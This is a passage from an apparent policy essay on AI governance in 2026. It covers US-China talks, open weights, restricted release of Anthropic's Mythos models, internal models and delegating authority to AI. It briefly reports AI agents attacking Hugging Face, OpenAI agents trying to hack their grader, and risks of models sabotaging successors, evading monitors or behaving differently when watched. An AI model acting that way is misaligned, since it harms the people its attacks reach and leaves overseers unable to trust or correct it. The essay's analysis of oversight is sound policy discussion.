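- *A regular dialogue* on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has renamed the whole field. China calls it the AI Dialogue. Its subject is AI in general, not only systems far beyond human experts.
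- *A communication channel for AI incidents*, which the press compared to the nuclear hotline.

The two sides also planned a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). During the visit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump continued to dismiss the idea that AI threatens humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

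The hotline could be useful if something like the Hugging Face attack crossed a border. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But the caller has to know what has happened and be willing to admit it. Amodei applauds the hotline, but neither it nor the dialogue limits how fast either country builds AI.

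The two governments started with the subjects where their interests overlap most. Both would lose if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and neither would weaken its position against the other by preventing that. Agreeing to limit the pace of AI development is much harder, because a limit could erase the leading country's advantage or make it permanent.

### Four strategies

Amodei's plan is one of several for dealing with China. The AI Futures Project would pause first and negotiate during the pause. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty to halt development. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose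 a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

| Strategy | America's first step | If China won't cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow within the lead (Amodei) | Pace development and hold export controls | Slow by no more than the lead | The lead is shorter than the time he wants |
| Pause, then negotiate (AI Futures Project) | Pause AI research and development | Resume, as slowly as possible without losing | China gains ground during the talks |
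| Halt by treaty (MIRI) | Form a coalition with China | No halt | Neither government is ready to sign |
| Deterrence (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Prepare to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance | Carry out the threat | A mistake could start a war |

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, sees the pause partly as a way to show China that America is serious. The signal is convincing because America gives up a lot by pausing. But the pause also puts American negotiators under time pressure. If America is six months ahead and stops completely, they have about six months before China catches up, or four if China is moving at one and a half times America's normal speed. Chinese negotiators could stall during that time. America could reduce this risk by announcing in advance when it would resume, and by asking China for an early step that inspectors could check, such as suspending its largest training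 run.

If the talks failed, Lifland would resume AI development slowly and try to slow China down too. That is close to Amodei's plan, except that America would already have lost part of its lead. Lifland accepts this loss because he expects alignment to take far longer than any lead could last. Amodei is more hopeful about alignment, so his plan depends less on China's cooperation.

A treaty would also have to set the point at which each country stops. If both stopped immediately, America would keep its lead for as long as the treaty lasted, so China would probably refuse. If both could continue up to the same fixed ceiling, China could catch up and then stop. America would lose its lead, but it would no longer have to worry about China taking the lead. Giving both countries the same ceiling is probably the only version with much chance of attracting both.

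### How could each side check the other?

MIRI's draft agreement assumes that the two countries do not trust each other. It would limit the number of operations in a training run, and inspectors would track AI chips and check what the chips are used for. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier to hide. People could go on using today's AI. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, think the agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but admit that governments lack the political will and that new ways of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

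Counting chips could work at first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the country would need about 29,000 of them running for 100 days. They would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. A foreign intelligence service would have a fair chance of noticing the building, the power lines or the purchases.

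Hiding gets easier as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for the same result falls to a third each year, the country would need about 3,200 chips after two years and 360 after four, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well as chips. But research is much harder to monitor. Satellites can't detect a few people working on an idea with a small computer, so inspectors would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

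Each government can check on the other with satellites, customs records and spies, without the other's permission. Other checks, such as visiting a data centre or reading its logs, require consent and could expose trade secrets. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains how the two kinds could work together after a serious accident had made both governments more willing to act. A treaty could begin with the checks that each side can do alone and add inspections later. Support for verification extends beyond people who want a halt. Salvador, who works at the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that technical checks would let America make agreements with China "without blind trust".

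Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that rivals would sabotage a state close to gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, Trump's plan to win the race cannot succeed, because China would not let the United States win. Each country would have to hold back to avoid an attack, even without a treaty.

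Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. Under the form of deterrence proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy", a government would have to strike before any attack, based on a guess about what a rival was building. AI research has no obvious moment when it becomes a bid for dominance. A government that waited too long would lose its chance to stop a rival, and one that moved too early might bomb a data centre that was training a medical model. Countries would also have a reason to hide their projects, which would make mistakes more likely. "Superintelligence Strategy" recognises the danger of escalation and suggests that states agree on clear rules and open some of their projects to inspection. Deterrence would therefore be safest between countries that already accepted many of the checks a treaty would include.

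## How widely should powerful AI be shared?

Even if the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models, they would still have to decide who could use the ones they already had. Sharing AI can mean letting an accountant use a chatbot, giving a bank early access to an unreleased model, or letting a laboratory download a model and retrain it. These forms of diffusion spread at different speeds.

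| What spreads | What sets the speed | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of finished products | How quickly people and organisations change the way they work | Yes, but few would want to |
| Access to the strongest models | A decision by the developer or its government | Yes, almost immediately |
| The ability to build or modify models | For building, chips and expertise; for modifying, the day someone publishes the weights | Not once people have copied the weights |

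An actor can therefore favour wide sharing in one sense and oppose it in another. Anthropic sells its public models to almost anyone, limits its most dangerous models to organisations it has vetted, and keeps the weights of all its models secret.

### The letter on open weights

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published an open letter asking the US government not to restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the shock of Kimi K3. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic was the only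 frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) makes an economic case and a security case for open weights. The economic case is that a hospital or a start-up can adapt a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices, keep its data on its own computers, and avoid being locked in to one supplier. Competition then spreads the gains from AI more widely. On security, the signatories say that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that they would never see in a closed one. They also fear that relying on a few closed models would create "a small number of single points of failure". They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them.

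Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that open models limit what closed developers can charge even if few customers switch. But OpenAI and Google signed even though they face the same pressure on prices. Signing did not commit anyone to publishing their best work. In October Meta kept its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, closed. Three days later it published the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open.

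Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement from Anthropic. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said that banning legitimate American businesses from using them would be pointless, because those businesses are unlikely to be terrorists or criminals. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whose weights it could keep secret. He wants export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and compulsory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

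Neither side wants a ban, and both favour testing, but they disagree about whether a restriction should have to wait for evidence of harm. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is reasonable for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it after the first accident, but developers can't withdraw an open model once they have released it. Amodei's position is therefore stronger for the most capable models.

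Amodei's tests could still amount to a ban on the strongest open models. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to ignore its safeguards, so a sensible tester would check whether it is safe without them. A closed model with the same abilities could pass with its safeguards on. Amodei hopes new training methods will make open models safer, and admits that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

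### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Open models help defenders most when defence is quick. If everyone gets a model that can find software flaws, the owner of a program can use it to find one, write a fix and send it to every user, perhaps within days. But Amodei worries that a capable model could also help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if all went well. Sharing the same model could therefore improve software security and still put more people at risk.

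This suggests that, as a rough rule, access to a model should stay restricted until defenders have done most of the repairs. The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A delay of months might be enough to repair the most important software, but not to prepare for a pandemic. For open models, tests for biological risk therefore matter more than tests for hacking.

In Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia replies that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since the agents ran on OpenAI's closed models. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, and nobody could have shut down every copy if thousands of people had been running the same models.

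Closed models are also worth stealing, so the safety of narrow access depends on how well the developer protects the weights. A thief who copied them would have a model that most defenders could not get, which in some ways is worse than open release.

### Who got Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company as saying AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

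Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners for the programme of the same name. Three run large cloud services (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom) and two sell security software (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

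By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would join if they met the company's security requirements. They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many others to have similar models within six to twelve months.

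Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, and Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck. Suppose the partners could repair 1,000 a month. They would clear the first 10,000 in ten months, probably about when rivals caught up. At 500 a month, between 4,000 and 7,000 would still be open when rival models arrived, even if nobody found more. A head start helps much less if the software's maintainers can't keep up, so money for repairs may do as much good as access to the model.

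Access to Anthropic's Mythos model was very uneven at first. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly confirmed, though four other large American banks reportedly had the model too. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reports that European banking sources told Reuters they knew of no European institution with access. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reports that euro-area finance ministers discussed the problem in May, but Washington had refused to give their banks access. OpenAI then offered European banks GPT-5.5, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement. Anthropic's caution had given OpenAI an opening, and European banks had learned that their defences depended on decisions made in America.

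### Should a company choose who gets it?

Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras (2026) objected to the "handpicked group" that got Mythos first. In *Workers and Watchdogs Need a Seat at the Table*, they argued that workers and public-interest groups should be involved as well as big companies. Anthropic had a good reason to start with companies that maintain widely used software. But some of them, including Amazon and Google, were also its investors, and outsiders could not tell how much that had influenced the choice.

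Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, objected to Anthropic having discretion over whether to release Mythos. If the company could choose to hold it back, it could also have chosen to release it. "No single company should have the discretion" to release systems that could damage national security or the economy, he said in a statement published by Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* suggests turning Glasswing into a permanent industry body, like the one American nuclear utilities joined after the accident at Three Mile Island. More companies would then share the decision, but all of them would be in the same industry.

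Other critics doubted the danger. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" that some of them began at OpenAI in 2019, when the company called GPT-2 too dangerous to publish. Such a warning is good publicity, but the danger was real, because Mythos helped its users find thousands of serious flaws.

The American government soon took over part of the decision about who gets access. It used export controls to suspend all access to Mythos 5, the next version, and to Claude Fable 5, then allowed some American organisations to regain access to Mythos 5. Parekh reports that Amodei now wants Congress to define how officials make such decisions, so that the decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

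By late 2026 Anthropic was offering one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in fields such as hacking and biology. Vetted security teams and biologists can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer limits. On a test of scientific research tasks the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, so the safeguards make little difference to most users, though they may hinder a virologist much more. Mythos 5.2 also cost about a third as much as the earlier Mythos Preview.

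This arrangement is better than having to choose between releasing a model to everyone and keeping it for a few dozen companies. But it works only with closed weights, because anyone who had the weights of Fable 5.2 could try to turn it into Mythos.

### The models only their developers can use

In 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the models inside AI companies were "not that far ahead" of those the public could use for free (quoted in Willison 2024). The gap between internal and public models now matters more. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses a METR chart to compare Anthropic's internal and public models between late February and late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's index of benchmarks. For comparison, OpenAI's o3 is 22 points ahead of GPT-4o on that index.

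The gap may soon grow. Parekh reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their best internal models are safe to release. Some want to use future models only internally, and others question whether to train them at all.

Companies can use unreleased models to build the next ones, so a rule that slowed only public release would leave the public further behind without slowing frontier development much. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that the most dangerous moment may come before release, when a company lets a misaligned model take over its AI research. It might be too late to intervene by the time anyone proposed selling that model's successors.

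The gap also concentrates power. According to Axios, Amodei in January listed AI companies among the main risks of powerful AI, because they control data centres and expertise and can influence many millions of users. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview by Patel (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel argued that Anthropic and OpenAI can outbid everyone else for computing power because they earn more from it. If he is right, open weights will be only a partial remedy, because someone running Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers can't match a company that runs millions of copies of a better model.

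### Patel's proposal to close the gap

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who conducted that interview, argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. He offers this as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period, during which a company could keep its new model secret.

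He thinks companies will otherwise release less and less. To sell a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and train the model in skills the company's own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this slows down work on the next model. Releases that threaten people's jobs could also provoke the public and the government. And a company that expects to reach superintelligence first will care less about this year's sales. According to an estimate in a leaked investor letter, quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year.

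Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested in June that AI companies still need revenue from the public. He wrote that they earn most of their profit on a model in the few months before competitors catch up, and that nobody would build a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument is convincing as long as investors want to see sales, but it would weaken if they became willing to fund research alone.

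Patel's main argument is that if a company doesn't trust its safeguards to stop a member of the public from making a weapon, no one has reason to trust them to stop the model from sabotaging its successor. He compares a company that keeps such a model for its own use to someone who decides a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with the baby.

The comparison is only partly fair. A model can be dangerous because it has bad aims, or because it obeys people who do. If it has bad aims, it is at least as dangerous inside the company as outside. But an obedient model that knows how to make a virus may be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous with a hundred million strangers, since only one of them has to trick it. Patel's rule would handle such a model badly if no safeguard were strong enough to prevent this, because the company could never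 release it and so could never use it for research either. Patel and many people who want a slower pace would probably accept that result.

Patel's rule would slow companies more than Amodei's. A company that needs 60 days to prepare a model for sale would wait at least 150 days from the end of training under Patel's rule, compared with 90 under the longer of the two periods Amodei suggests. Every day saved on preparation would bring the next model a day closer. That would encourage companies to get better at building safeguards, but also to release models before the safeguards were ready. The rule would therefore need an outside test before release.

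Patel would let companies train the public version to refuse advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. But then public use would not test the skill that makes the internal version most dangerous. AdamYedidia, who supports the proposal, doubts that three months of public use without incident would show that a model can safely build its successor. Those months would still give outsiders time to study the model and governments time to see what was coming, which may be the best reason to adopt the rule.

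### Can use grow while the frontier slows?

According to Huxiu, Amodei said at Dreamforce that companies get only 5% to 10% of what existing models could give them. If so, pacing development need not hurt business much, because companies could keep getting more from the models they already have. In 정's slightly different version, the AI now in use delivers 5% to 10% of the technology's total potential. If that potential includes models nobody has built yet, the number doesn't show that use could keep growing without them.

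If Huxiu's version is right, companies could get ten to twenty times as much from the models they already have. Even if they doubled their gains every year, they would need between three and four and a half years to reach that limit, which is longer than the slowdown Amodei wants. But the percentage is his own estimate, and it suits a company that sells those models.

Better models also add value that businesses may not get from using old ones better. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%. A business could not easily have closed that gap by writing better instructions for the older model. Businesses would therefore lose some value from pacing, though less than if they were already using AI well.

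Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that use lags behind invention because people and institutions change slowly, however fast the technology improves. Factory owners took decades to get much out of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too. Patel, who expects much faster progress in AI itself, agrees that labour statistics do not yet show AI automating any white-collar job from end to end.

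Their view supports Amodei's claim that a slower frontier would cost businesses little, but they favour different policies. They think limits on who has powerful AI concentrate power and are hard to enforce, and they would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Glasswing does some of both, since it restricts access to a model to strengthen those defences.

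Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies a similar idea to rivalry between states. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new science, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and used machine tools in far more industries. If AI follows this pattern, America would lose little by giving up a few months of progress at the frontier, and would lose more if its hospitals and factories were slow to adopt models they could already buy. The July letter makes much the same argument when it says that no single frontier model will decide who leads in AI.

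Both theories are based on technologies that could not improve themselves. An electric motor had no effect until someone installed it, but an AI model can speed up AI research inside the company that built it before any customer uses it. Slow adoption gives workers and businesses time to adjust, but little protection against accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

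## How much should people hand over to AI systems?

Businesses and governments that adopt AI also have to decide how much it may do without human approval, and they can expand that authority in steps.

| Rung | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Decide and act | An executive asks Claude which deals are likely to fall through |
| AI acts with approval | Approve each action before it takes effect | A doctor signs off an AI's prescription |
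| AI acts under review | Check afterwards and correct mistakes | A doctor looks at prescriptions the AI has already issued |
| AI acts alone | Set limits and step in when something goes wrong | A driverless car |
| AI decides what others may do | Obey, or appeal if they can | An AI that divides up a country's income |

Utah is giving one AI system more autonomy in stages. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne, based on photographs of the patient's face. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance. For roughly the next 500, doctors check prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and then the checks become lighter. Doctors take over if a patient does not improve or needs a drug that isn't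 applied to the skin.

Nolla remains responsible for what its AI does. The company's agreement with the Utah Office of AI Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars it from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause.

Utah's medical licensing board objected to an earlier pilot in the state, in which an AI from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes since January 2026. The AI must pass complicated cases to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for one, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether such renewals met the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the system was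 "operating safely at the standard of care". After about three months the state had two monthly reports from the company, which is a reasonable basis for continuing the pilot while doctors still oversee the system but too little to justify removing them.

### The review bottleneck

Checking an AI's work takes time, so a company that stops checking can move faster than one that keeps checking. Suppose two companies improve similar software in steps, and each step builds on the one before. The AI needs an hour for each step. An engineer at the careful company spends another hour checking it, while the other company skips the check. The table shows what happens as the AI gets faster.

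| AI's time per step | Careful company's time | Other company's time | Advantage from skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times |
| 36 seconds | About 61 minutes | 36 seconds | About 100 times |

The check takes an hour in every row, but skipping it becomes more tempting as the AI gets faster. This pushes companies to hand more over to AI, even if nobody has shown that the faster AI is more trustworthy.

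Skipping the check also means releasing more faults. Suppose one step in 50 contains a serious fault and the engineer catches four faults out of five. If the AI takes six minutes per step, the careful company releases a serious fault about once every seven weeks, while its rival releases more than one a day. The rival might accept that if its customers tolerate the faults, or if other people suffer most of the harm.

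Some projects are already too large for one person to check by reading. Genewein and colleagues mention one that translated 500,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in under two weeks. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would need more than seven months to read the result. Automated tests can do some of the checking by comparing the translated program with the original, but new software often has no earlier version to compare it with.

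A company can also have people check a random sample of an AI's work, or have a second AI check it. Both save time by delegating more, and the second AI may miss the mistakes the first one made. If a law required every company to keep human review, no company could get ahead by dropping it, but all of them would have to work at the speed of their reviewers. A waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one works partly in the same way.

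### Losing control in small steps

People could lose control of society without deciding to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, who spend much of it on things they want. A government that relies on taxing those workers has a reason to listen to them, and it would have less reason if it came to rely on taxing AI companies' profits instead.

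Each step towards that point could look sensible. A company lets AI choose its suppliers because its rivals have done so. Its workers lose bargaining power, and the company can spend its higher profits on lobbying against rules that would protect them. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to check its work. New dermatologists will also have fewer simple acne cases to learn from if AI handles them.

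People might still get richer as they lost influence, so the loss might not show up in economic statistics. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities. All of this could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems is not enough.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that this story leaves out resistance. He says all the feedback in it makes things worse, as if people would slide towards catastrophe without fighting back. People act on what they expect, much as customers who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict before the AI arrives.

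Dean Ball of OpenAI rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will inevitably end up running companies and governments. In a lecture covered in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he pointed out that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. He conceded that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI began to outperform those run by people.

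Jedlička is right that people will resist, as Utah's medical board did. But the board lost, and strikes and boycotts work only while companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed and tried to act, companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politics and culture that people would need to stop them. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, before people have lost much of their influence.

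### The November 2026 dispute

Some people in the industry would hand over control on purpose. The blogger Scott Alexander has written that if people built a godlike AI and were sure it shared their aims, he would prefer to let it decide where humanity goes next. Teslo (2026) quotes this in *Handing over humanity* and asks how anyone could be sure enough of the AI's benevolence.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that a similar view was common inside Anthropic. Her unnamed sources said some employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

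Mills linked the view to several of Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei said that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources in the economy according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

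Rival executives had already begun to criticise the idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future" and, at a *New York Times* conference, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

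Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he also called "a terrible idea", and letting it complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks giving AI more freedom with such tasks would save many lives, but that some uses may need to slow or stop to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its successors without enough supervision.

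Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI agreed with him about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

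Most of those remarks fit his distinction. Someone can want AI to drive ambulances without wanting it to write the traffic laws. The remark about distributing resources, which he offered only as one possibility, fits less well because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The distinction also blurs in ordinary cases. An AI that decides which patient gets the next donated kidney is completing a task but also deciding who may live. And if Kulveit and colleagues are right, enough delegated tasks could add up to government by AI without anyone voting for it.

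His complaint about slogans was also fair. Wang and Altman had rejected handing society over to AI, which almost nobody in the dispute publicly defended, but in those statements they didn't name any task that their companies would refuse to automate.

### What people gain and what they risk

The simplest reason to delegate more is that AI may make fewer mistakes than people. If driverless cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, requiring human drivers leads to more deaths. Delegation can also make a service cheaper and easier to get. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reports that Nolla charges patients $4.99 a month, and that Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, mentions the state's shortage of health workers and long waits for care.

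AI could also speed up science. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that in November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians lose little by delegating a proof, because they can check each step even if they could never have found the proof themselves. Designing a new drug is harder to delegate, because nobody can confirm that the drug is safe just by reading how the AI designed it.

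In cyberdefence, a defender who needs a person to approve each response may be too slow against attackers who don't. In October a hacker used AI agents to break into more than a hundred company websites. The same month, AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) says some people call this discovery "Black October". But the need for speed justifies only some kinds of delegation. A company could let AI disconnect a server without approval, because staff can reconnect it an hour later, but still require a person to approve a counterattack on somebody else's network.

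People can't undo some mistakes, which is also one of the main reasons to keep humans in charge. Another is accountability. Nolla can compensate a patient, but compensation is a poor remedy for someone an AI has wrongly sent to prison, and citizens can't vote an AI out of office. A third reason is that no one has shown that highly capable models will stay aligned when they work alone, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face are evidence that they may not.

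Keeping a person in the process does not solve these problems if that person can't follow what the AI is doing. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". A manager who approves 500 recommendations a day without understanding them is officially in control, but in practice the AI makes the decisions.

### Three attempts to draw a line

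*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) describes a draft code, published in September, that tells Microsoft's models to rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than get round the rules. OpenAI's agents did the opposite in July when they tried to hack the system that graded them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it plans to use a revised version to guide its development work from 2027. The code could make every level of delegation to AI safer if training makes models obey it, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

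On 30 November OpenAI's leaders wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. The first capability limit they propose would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is more useful than a general promise of control because researchers can measure how often a model evades its monitors. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

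The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

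Burnham's principle clearly rules out government by AI, but it is less clear how it applies to an AI that prescribes acne cream while doctors check a sample of its decisions. Utah could argue that people are in control because the state can end the pilot. Its medical board could argue that they aren't, because most patients don't see a doctor. A compact would need to specify which decisions require approval in advance and which need only a review.

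### When to move up a rung

For routine tasks, people can start by counting mistakes. If an AI treats *n* patients and seriously harms none of them, people can be about 95% confident that its true rate of serious harm is below 3/*n*. A hundred patients without serious harm would therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and 600 would rule out rates above 0.5%. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, the first 600 patients would have only an 11% chance of including a case, and Utah would need about 15,000 patients without serious harm to rule out that rate. Nolla says it tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, which helps if those cases resembled the patients who now sign up.

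The number of cases needed depends on how bad a mistake could be. Six hundred patients may be enough for a skin cream, since a rash usually heals when the patient stops using it, but would not be enough for chemotherapy. AI also needs a larger safety margin than a single doctor does, because a fault in a widely used model can harm everyone who relies on it at about the same time, while a doctor's bad habits harm only that doctor's patients.

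Before reducing supervision, an organisation should also test how well that supervision works. It could plant known mistakes among the AI's decisions to see whether reviewers catch them, and check whether the AI passes difficult cases to a person. It should also make sure its staff can still do the work if they have to switch the AI off, because a hospital that no longer employs anyone who can prescribe can't take prescribing back from an AI.

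Counting a model's mistakes is a less reliable way to judge how far to trust it if the model behaves differently when there are signs that people are watching. Researchers would then need evidence from checks the model could not predict, and from methods that reveal why it acted as it did. A clean record should count for less when a model could do more harm by deceiving its supervisors.

No amount of evidence that an AI behaves well would be enough to justify a permanent transfer of power to it. A trial that people can end would show only how the AI behaves while they can still switch it off. Even perfect evidence that an AI would govern well would not show that people had agreed to let it, and most of humanity has had no part in the discussion.

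## Who has the right to set the pace?

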